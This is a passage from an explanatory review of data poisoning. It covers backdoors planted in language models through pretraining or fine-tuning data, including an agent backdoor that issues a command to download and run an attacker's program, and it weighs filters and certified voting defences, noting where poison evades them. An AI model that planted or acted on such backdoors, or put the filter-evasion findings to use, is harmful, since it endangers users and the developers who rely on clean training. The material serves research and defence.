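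Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that such campaigns are "pretty effective" and need little material. The DuckDuckGo case supports this only for search answers. Researchers have used controlled experiments to study the separate question of whether a small number of documents can change a trained language model.

None of these incidents is a documented case of a successful transferred poisoning attack. Such a case would require evidence that an attacker built poisoned samples using a surrogate model and that someone else's model, trained on data the attacker only partly controlled, then made the intended error. The AutoML trials come closest, but the researchers supplied the entire training set.

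The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that such attacks do not happen. A targeted attack can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, so the model's owner may never look for one. Even an owner who notices a strange error would have to find the poison in the training data and show that someone had planted it.

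## Poisoning language models of unknown design

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text, much of it from the public web. They then train the model on smaller sets of questions, answers and tasks to turn it into a chatbot or an agent that can operate a computer. Outsiders can add to the pretraining text by publishing web pages, but they can seldom reach the later training data.

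Poison for a language model can be ordinary text that pairs a trigger with a response, unlike the pixel changes in the image attacks. Any model trained on enough examples may learn the pairing, so the attacker does not have to tailor the text to one network and may not need a surrogate. Some attacks, such as the one in *Winter Soldier*, are exceptions.

### The FAIL dimensions for text

| Dimension | What it covers for a language model | What an outsider usually lacks |
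|---|---|---|
| Features | The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, and the format in which the model receives conversations | The conversation format and any hidden instructions |
| Algorithm | Architecture, size, learning rate and later training stages | Nearly all of it |
| Instances | The rest of the training text | The exact mixture, though much of it is public |
| Leverage | The text that the attacker can publish | Control over how much of it the developer keeps and when the model sees it |

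Features hidden from the attacker almost stopped StingRay's attack on Drebin. Such features are a smaller obstacle in attacks on language models because the attacker can read and write the same words that the victim's model processes, however the tokeniser divides them. The main uncertainties are whether models of different sizes learn the poisoned association, how much other text dilutes it and whether it survives later training.

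### A near-constant number of documents

Larger models train on more text, so an attacker who has to poison a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%, needs more poisoned samples for a larger model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether this number has to grow at all.

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, which gave corpora of 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each corpus had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it, and the researchers trained three models for each set-up, 72 in total.

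The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A perplexity of 200 means that each token is as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely ones. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were too few.

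The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest corpus. Poisoning 0.1% of that corpus would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. For comparison, Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

Larger models may need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset the dilution. But extra clean text also made little difference when the model size stayed the same, probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger and so teaches the model nothing that contradicts the poison.

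The researchers found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. They continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, varying the poisoned share of the batches from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The attack needed more samples when they were concentrated in a few batches, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates.

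### Unknown settings during fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later fine-tuning stage. One target was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service without knowing its design or the details of its training. As in the AutoML trials, they supplied the whole training set. The language-switching backdoor succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poison samples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples.

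They fitted a formula to these results:

success ≈ (2/n)^(c^β),

where n is the number of training samples, β is the number of poison samples and c is a constant a little below 1. Solving for β gives

β = ln[ln(n/2) / ln(1/success)] / ln(1/c).

The formula includes the size of the training set only as the logarithm of a logarithm. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 samples therefore raises the poison needed for 80% success by only about 17%. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one summarises the experiment and should not be treated as a law.

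The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 training samples, dividing it by 16 raised the number of poison samples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. An attacker who misjudges the learning rate could therefore misestimate the number of poison samples needed by a factor of more than four, while a hundredfold error about the amount of clean data would barely change the estimate.

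### What clean training removed

The researchers chose gibberish and a change of language partly because they could measure these simple behaviours during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests is harder to study, since a model without safety training may comply anyway.

Further clean training weakened these backdoors. In the partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, the language switch faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a backdoor for harmful requests almost disappeared after fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples.

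The researchers also simulated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This cut the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 50 to 100 examples produced most of the drop. However, the training directly opposed the planted behaviour. Developers can train against harms they expect, such as dangerous advice, but may not anticipate the one an attacker has chosen.

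### A backdoor that survived

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour through a longer training process. The backdoor made a command-line agent issue a command to download and run the attacker's program. The attacker could add text to the pretraining corpus but did not know the architecture, tokeniser, clean data, training settings or conversation format.

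The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then trained the models in three stages without poison: on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and through reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

Each trigger was either a rare string, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, or ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. The table gives success rates after all the clean training, averaged over three training runs.

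| Model size | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 samples | Ordinary trigger, single sample | Rare trigger, any of 32 samples | Rare trigger, single sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of 92.7% counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 sampled responses contains the command. Suppose every response to every prompt had the same independent chance p of containing it. Then

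1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927,

which gives p ≈ 0.08, or 8% per run. The measured rate was 50.9%, so the prompts can't all have been equally vulnerable. For example, both figures would roughly fit if the command appeared every time on 48% of prompts and 6% of the time on the rest. The chance that one request triggers the backdoor is therefore about half, which is well below the headline figure but far above 8%.

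The result also varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed. With the ordinary trigger, the single-sample rate ranged from 37% to 62% for the largest model and from 1.5% to 26% for the middle-sized one. An attacker gets only one such run, because the victim trains the model once.

Clean training did not remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the 32-sample rate was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the first, second and third clean stages. It had averaged only 30% right after pretraining, before the model could follow the conversation format. Learning that format apparently let the model act on an association it had already acquired. Unlike the simulated safety training of Souly and colleagues, the clean stages did not train against the planted behaviour.

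The style of the poison also mattered. Documents that described the association in prose reached 92.7%, while imitation conversations reached 3.2%. None of the imitations used the victim's conversation format, which the attacker was assumed not to know. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model learns a general belief from prose and can apply it in any format, whereas later training easily overwrites a pattern of response. They did not test this explanation directly, but the results fit the idea that poison transfers better when it depends less on the victim's design.

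The owner of a poisoned model would have had little reason to suspect it. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. After the later training, poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of responses without the trigger, and clean models never issued it.

### Limits of the agent study

The researchers assumed that the attacker didn't know the victim's design, but they tested only three sizes of one architecture, with one tokeniser, one source of web text and one later training process. The results show that this attack needs no access to the victim, but not how its success would change with a different kind of model or corpus.

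Because the same language model wrote the poison documents and the test prompts, they may have resembled each other more than an attacker's documents would resemble real requests, even though their topics and styles did not overlap. The researchers also counted the commands in the agent's output without running them. A separate language model judged that, of the commands it checked, 98.5% would have worked for the ordinary trigger and 93.7% for the rare one.

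The increase with model size is clear for the ordinary trigger, but all the models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The smallest model therefore had 167 tokens per parameter and the largest had 25, whereas developers usually train larger models on more text. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they acknowledge that nobody has confirmed this and that commercial developers often add a stage of training on high-quality text, which might weaken the backdoor.

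### Where 250 documents were too few

Hu and colleagues also tried 250 poison documents in five training runs across all three model sizes. After the clean training, the attack succeeded on 0.0% of prompts in every run.

This does not directly contradict the earlier result, because the documents were much shorter, averaging about 200 tokens compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiments. The 250 documents therefore contained only about 50,000 tokens. A closer comparison is a run on the largest model with 2,500 documents, or 500,000 tokens. With the rare trigger, that attack succeeded at least once in 32 responses for 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single responses. A similar amount of text had been more than enough to teach gibberish, but producing the command was harder to teach and also had to survive the later training.

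Three other runs kept the number of documents at 50,000 while the model and corpus grew. All used the rare trigger.

| Model size | Corpus | Poisoned share | Success, any of 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The three rates differ, whereas they should be similar if the number of documents alone determined success. However, each rate comes from a single run, and chance has a large effect. The 20.8% rate is higher than in any of the three main runs for the same model size, which used about ten times as many poison documents and reached at most 9.4%. The claim that a near-constant number of poison documents is enough is therefore well supported for gibberish but unsettled for the agent backdoor.

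### Poison sets chosen on one model and tried on nine

The choice of poison examples can matter as much as their number. In fine-tuning experiments on LLaMA-3-8B, *Pick Your Poison* kept the model, the clean data and the number of poison examples fixed and changed only which poison examples were used. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80%.

To test whether a set chosen for one model also suits another, the researchers took ten sets selected on LLaMA-3-8B and ten random sets, and fine-tuned nine other models on each. Five were other LLaMA models, and four came from the Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. The planted behaviours were refusing harmless requests, agreeing to harmful ones and answering with a destructive command.

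Many of the selected sets did better than the average of the random sets across the nine models for the refusal and harmful-request backdoors, but the results for the command backdoor were uneven. The best selected set beat the best random set on six of the nine models for refusals, six for harmful requests and four for the command.

These counts are weak evidence that the advantage transfers. If selection made no difference, a set would still win on six or more of nine models about 25% of the time. For refusals, the two best sets were nearly equal on eight of the models. On the Mistral model, a random set was far better than any selected one at planting the command. The researchers measured the loss, which is higher when the model assigns the attacker's response a lower probability, so the figures do not show how often the backdoor would have worked.

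The comparison also tests only how much careful selection adds. A random set of poison examples teaches the same association and may work on a new model without any tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, on 200 clean examples and two randomly chosen poison examples, the average success rate was 16%.

The victim's training procedure can also determine whether an attack succeeds. The researchers doubled the amount of clean data while keeping the selected poison sets. The success rate fell to 0% when each update used the whole training set, but reached 71% in some runs when each update used a small batch, as is usual.

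### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can even increase the effect of poison. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, each containing a trigger. When all the data was poisoned, the model gave misaligned responses to the trigger about 7% of the time, much like a model that had not been fine-tuned. When only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16%.

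They explain this with a simple regression. Suppose a model predicts the unwanted trait with the score

a × task + b × trigger,

where "task" and "trigger" are 1 if present and 0 if absent. Every poison example contains both, so training requires only that a + b = 1, and regularisation favours putting the weight on the task. With a = 1 and b = 0, the trigger has no effect outside that task. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait, which forces a to 0 and b to 1. The model now associates the trait with the trigger.

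The effect needs clean data that resembles the poison but lacks the trigger. Clarke and colleagues demonstrated it only in small models, with data sets built for the purpose. Still, the effect means an attacker who tests poison on its own may underestimate how well it works. In the terms of the StingRay experiments, potential success would then exceed perceived success.

### Traits that pass between related models

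Some poison for language models depends on the victim's design. In subliminal learning, described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text has no visible connection to the trait. For example, strings of random numbers from a model that likes owls can make another model like them too. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect almost vanished when a Qwen model learned from the output of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which suggests that the two models need a shared base. The paper's modified version of the attack worked between models from different developers in nearly all the combinations tested, and its success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned rather than the number of poisoned samples.

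## What defences stop

Suciu and colleagues ask whether a defence depends on keeping something secret from the attacker, and whether it limits what the attacker can do even without secrecy. They call the second property hardening. A malware detector with undisclosed features relies on secrecy. Hardening has to work even when the attacker's surrogate model is a perfect copy of the victim's. Some training choices that owners usually make for other reasons, such as strong regularisation and data augmentation, also harden a model to some extent.

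### Three defences tested against StingRay

Suciu and colleagues tested three defences that look for poison in the training data. RONI (reject on negative impact) comes from research on spam filters. It trains classifiers with and without each training sample and rejects any sample that lowers performance by more than a threshold. The original version needs a clean data set to measure performance. Suciu and colleagues assumed that the owner has none, so they ran RONI in rounds. They began with a high threshold, which catches only the most harmful samples, and lowered it as the data became cleaner.

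They also designed a targeted variant, tRONI, which measures each sample's effect on one input the model is known to have misclassified. The owner chooses several small subsets of the training data that produce classifiers that get this input right. The owner then adds the suspect sample to each subset, retrains, and rejects the sample if too many of the new classifiers get the input wrong. tRONI is a tool for investigating an attack, since the owner must already have noticed the error.

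Micromodels come from network intrusion detection. The owner divides the training data by date, trains a separate model on each period, and lets the models vote on whether each training sample is suspicious. The method assumes an attack is brief enough to contaminate only a few periods, so most models stay clean.

The table gives the share of successful StingRay attacks that each defence fixed, with the PDR afterwards in brackets.

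| Application | RONI | tRONI | Micromodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Malware | 0% (0.98) | 15% (0.98) | Rejected all the training data |
| Exploits | 0% (0.97) | 40% (0.67) | 0% (0.33) |
| Breaches | Timed out | 20% (0.96) | 55% (0.91) |

Suciu and colleagues did not test RONI, tRONI or micromodels on images. RONI and tRONI would have required training more than 50,000 networks for each threshold, and micromodels need dates, which the images lacked. On malware, RONI often ran out of time, so the researchers tested the defences on only the 97 successful attacks for which it finished, about a ninth of the roughly 860 that succeeded. Those 97 may not be typical of all the successful attacks.

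The PDR shows that some defences did more damage than the attack. The exploit predictor started with an F1 score of only 0.40. A PDR of 0.67 lowers that to about 0.27, and a PDR of 0.33 lowers it to about 0.13. Micromodels identified the poisoned records for this predictor, but also marked many genuinely exploited flaws as suspicious. Without those examples, the predictor presumably could no longer recognise an exploited flaw, which would explain why none of the attacks on it were fixed.

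Micromodels did best on the breach predictor, whose features describe changes over time. They fixed more than half of the attacks but lowered the F1 score from 0.60 to about 0.55. This result does not fit Suciu and colleagues' conclusion that StingRay easily bypasses existing defences wherever those defences can run, though the conclusion is well supported for RONI.

### Why checks on single samples fail

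RONI and tRONI assume that a poison sample does noticeable harm by itself. Suppose a detector scores a malicious app 3 points above the detection threshold, and each poison sample lowers that score by 0.1. Adding one sample to clean data leaves the app 2.9 points above the threshold, so it is still detected. Adding forty puts it 1 point below, and it passes. Removing any one of the forty leaves it 0.9 points below, so it still passes. Checking one sample at a time therefore finds nothing, whether the check adds a sample to clean data or removes one from poisoned data.

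The effects of individual samples are less additive in real training, and tRONI partly avoids the problem by using small subsets, where each sample has more influence. It worked best on the exploit predictor, where the average attack used seven records and each one contributed a larger share of the effect. Suciu and colleagues also attribute this result to the attacker's limited leverage in that application.

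Lowering the rejection threshold catches more poison but also discards more clean data. In a separate test on a few dozen targets, Suciu and colleagues grouped poison samples by how much harm the attacker had measured. Both versions of RONI missed most of the low-impact samples, and the number they caught rose steadily as the threshold fell. An attacker who expects this can make weaker samples and use more of them. StingRay filters samples by negative impact for that purpose, although it is unclear whether the researchers used the filter for the results in the table.

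### Secrecy and leverage as policies

Suciu and colleagues call feature secrecy "the most promising direction for achieving attack resilience" for linear classifiers, because StingRay almost stopped working on Drebin when the attacker lacked some of the features. Secrecy takes little effort if the features are already proprietary, and the owner does not have to recognise any poison.

Keeping features secret is a weak defence if the secret leaks, and the owner may not know when this has happened. Suciu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also change a hidden feature indirectly or find a substitute for it. For example, if a detector keeps a program's reputation score secret, an attacker can still guess that the score exists and that it depends on how many people install the program. If the feature list becomes public, the owner has to find new features that work equally well.

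Attacks on the labelling process avoid the problem of hidden features. Yang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the detector's features, algorithm or training data, and could only submit files to antivirus engines and see the labels. They tested eight detectors that used six kinds of features. With 100 poison samples per target, the detectors misclassified 92% of 60 targets on average, and the strongest of six defences reduced this only to 82%. With five samples per target, the rate without a defence was 56%.

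Those figures come from a labelling service that the researchers built from 13 antivirus engines. On VirusTotal, which uses more than 70 engines, altered harmless programs went from no detections to an average of 26, enough for a malicious label under common rules. Altered malware fell from 52 detections to 29, still far too many for a benign label. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that attackers can get harmless programs labelled malicious than that they can get malware labelled benign. In either case, keeping features secret would help little, and an owner would do better to check the labels against a second source.

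Unlike secrecy, limits on leverage still apply when the attacker knows everything. Suciu and colleagues suggest drawing features from uncorrelated sources, so that an attacker who controls one source cannot change features from the others. The exploit predictor they attacked already worked this way, since an attacker could post tweets but not edit its databases, and only 6% of attacks succeeded.

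Using several data sources offers little protection if one action can affect them all. The breach predictor used several blacklists, but an attacker who broke into an organisation could damage its reputation on all of them. The predictor's owner therefore has to work out what an attacker would need to do to change each feature, rather than just count the sources.

Limited leverage, where the attacker can change only some features, also tends to make an attack harder rather than prevent it. In the Windows malware experiments of Severi and colleagues, doubling the amount of poison made up for the features the attacker could not change. On images, StingRay succeeded at least as often when the attacker could alter only some pixels as when they could alter all of them.

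### Guarantees from voting

A certified defence comes with a proof that a prediction will not change unless the attacker alters more than a stated amount of the training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives such a proof for a method that trains many models on separate parts of the data, as the micromodel defence does, and has them vote on each new input. The defender does not have to identify the poison or assume that it arrived within a short period.

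A fixed formula, called a hash function, assigns each training sample to one of k partitions. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and used the remainder after dividing by k. A sample's partition depends only on that sample, so an attacker who adds one sample cannot move any other to a different partition. The owner then trains one model on each partition and chooses the label that the most models predict.

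An added sample ends up in one partition and can change at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If label c wins with n_c votes, the number of added or deleted samples that the prediction is certain to withstand is

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋,

where the maximum is over all other labels c′, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The term 1[c′ < c] is 1 if c′ has a lower number than c and 0 otherwise, because ties go to the label with the lower number.

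Suppose 250 models vote on a picture, with 140 votes for "dog", 60 for "cat" and 50 for other labels. Forty poison samples could at most produce a tie at 100 votes each. Ties go to the label with the lower label number, so the guarantee covers 40 samples if that label is "dog" and 39 if it is "cat". Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the altered version may belong to a different partition. The guarantee therefore covers only 20 altered samples in the first case and 19 in the second.

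The proof requires that the same data always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sorted the samples before training and fixed the random seed. It makes no assumption about the attacker, who may know the hash function, the seed and every training sample. Transferability therefore does not matter within the budget, since even a perfect surrogate would not help the attacker.

An owner can also calculate the guarantee without a clean data set. The theorem applies to any two training sets that differ by at most ρ samples, so the owner can count the votes of models trained on possibly poisoned data. If no more than ρ samples were added, models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because the proof covers only the effect of poisoning, not ordinary errors.

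This approach reduces accuracy because each model is trained on so little data. The last column below gives the largest number of added or deleted samples for which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and covered by the guarantee.

| Data set | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy without poison | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
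| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | None |

The method loses little accuracy on digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples. On CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network can reach about 95% accuracy, even the version with 50 models loses roughly 25 percentage points. Using more models raises the largest possible guarantee, which is k/2 for k models, but it also makes each model less accurate and scatters the votes. With 250 models, each one was right only 35% of the time, so an average picture got about 88 votes for the correct label. A picture with 140 votes is therefore unusually safe. With 1,000 models, no figure is possible because the ensemble misclassified more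 than half of the images.

These guarantees cover few changes compared with the number made in published attacks. StingRay used 16 poison images on average, more than the nine changes covered on CIFAR-10. The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues altered 500 images in its tests of training from scratch, which counts as 1,000 changes. An attack that exceeds the guarantee may still fail, but the proof doesn't rule out its success.

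Guarantees are much larger when the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn general features from all the images and needs its own partition only for the labels. Levine and Feizi's label-only version withstood 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 with 89% accuracy. It does not cover clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes the images.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) improved this result by calculating how many changed labels each model can withstand. The usual proof pessimistically assumes that one changed label can flip any model's vote. Suppose ten models vote eight to two, ties favour the winner, and flipping any one model takes 50 changed labels. The usual proof guarantees the prediction against three changes. But the attacker has to flip four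 models, which takes 200 changes, so the prediction is safe against 199.

On CIFAR-10, ten models certified in this way withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels than 1,000 models did, measured by the median over test images, so an owner may not need to split the data into so many parts. The main results are for idealised, infinitely wide networks, whose training is simple enough to analyse exactly, and they too apply only to changed labels.

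Other researchers have extended voting to new kinds of data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies it to networks of linked items, where the owner must make sure that poisoning one item cannot move others between partitions. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies it to language models by treating each next token as a label to vote on.

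### Filters for clean-label poison

Most owners will not accept such a loss of accuracy, so a large part of the research is on filters that remove suspected poison and leave training unchanged. Unlike a certified defence, a filter has been shown to work only against the attacks used to test it. *SoK* (2025), a review of defences against backdoors, found no common standard for such tests. Researchers often test with small amounts of poison, which favours the defence, and many defences reduce accuracy even when there is no attack.

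*SAGE* reports some of the best recent results on image attacks. The owner starts with a few training images that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. By default, there are two clean images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on other pictures measures how similar each remaining image is to these 22, and the filter estimates the probability of poison as

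g = Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ).

sⱼ is the similarity to confirmed image j, gⱼ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ sets how strongly the closest matches dominate. The owner removes any image whose probability of being poisoned is at least 0.5. Clean confirmed images outnumber poisoned ones ten to one, so the owner removes an image only if the poisoned ones have, on average, at least ten times the weight of the clean ones.

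*SAGE* compared this filter with several others. Deep k-NN removes an image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. EPIC removes images whose training gradients are isolated from the rest, and Meta-Sift ranks images by how likely they are to be clean. The table covers attacks with 500 poison images and changes of up to 16 out of 255 colour levels. The last three columns are for gradient matching.

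| Filter | Bullseye Polytope success | Gradient matching success | Poison images found | Images removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% | – | – | 94.9% |
| *SAGE* | 0% | 5% | 480 | 897 | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 0% | 10% | 39 | 225 | 90.1% |
| EPIC | 15% | 5% | 60 | 20,174 | 87.9% |
| Meta-Sift | 35% | 40% | 51 | 1,000 | 89.5% |

*SAGE* found nearly all the poison and discarded less than 2% of the data, while EPIC discarded 40% of the data and still missed most of the poison. The attack success rates are less precise because each is based on 20 attacks, so a rate of 5% is a single success.

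The comparison with no filter also looks doubtful for gradient matching. Deep k-NN removed fewer than 0.5% of the training images, which should hardly affect accuracy, but accuracy fell by almost five percentage points. It fell by a similar amount with the other filters, which suggests that the filtered and unfiltered models differed in some other way, perhaps in how the researchers trained them. If so, that difference may also explain part of the fall in attack success. It would not affect the number of poison images found.

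*SAGE* was less effective against backdoors. It cut the success rates of four clean-label backdoor attacks from 90–94% to 13–46%. One competing filter did better on all four, but it left the model only 46–55% accurate.

The method also depends on someone having found two poison images, which may be difficult. In a study that *SAGE* cites, professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poison images of this kind. An owner is most likely to have identified some after investigating a successful attack.

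None of the attacks in these *SAGE* experiments was designed to avoid the filter. *SAGE* argues that an attacker would find it hard to make each poison image less similar to the confirmed ones, or more similar to clean images, without knowing which images the owner has confirmed. This argument relies partly on keeping the confirmed images secret, and it needs to be tested. Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that attackers have defeated earlier filters by adapting to them.

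Poisoned data can get past defences even when the attacker doesn't know which defence the victim uses. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, such an attacker only had to balance damage against the risk of looking unusual. The poison got past existing defences for models that predict numbers, and some defended models did worse than undefended ones. An attacker who knew the defence could presumably do at least as well.

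Filters for language models show the same weakness. A filter in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) found 90% of the poison at first but 74% after the attacker adapted, although a separate check on the trained models still flagged every poisoned one. Draganov and colleagues designed poison that survived filtering even when the defender had a full description of the attack.

### Protecting the easiest targets

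An owner with limited resources can concentrate on the inputs that an attacker could most easily target. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* recommends extra protection for inputs with low ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), such as manual inspection or a certified defence. EPA requires the correct label, which an owner may not have for new inputs. The paper therefore offers a substitute, the dominant prediction score:

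DPS = max_y (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1[hₘₙ(t) = y].

A picture's DPS is the share of predictions that give its most common label, over M training runs of N passes each. If a network labels a picture "dog" in 3,000 of 4,000 predictions and "cat" in the rest, the picture's DPS is 0.75, regardless of the correct label.

DPS is only a rough guide. Among 200 aeroplane pictures, its correlation with attack success was −0.39 for Bullseye Polytope and −0.10 for gradient matching, weaker than EPA's in both cases. An input can also have a high DPS because the network is consistently wrong about it. But among the 20% of CIFAR-10 test images with the highest DPS, the most common label was correct 99.6% of the time.

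The owner can rank only the inputs they already have. Ranking therefore suits a company that wants to ensure a detector never blocks the company's own software, or a system that must recognise a known list of faces. It is much less useful against a malware author, whose target may be a program the owner has never seen.
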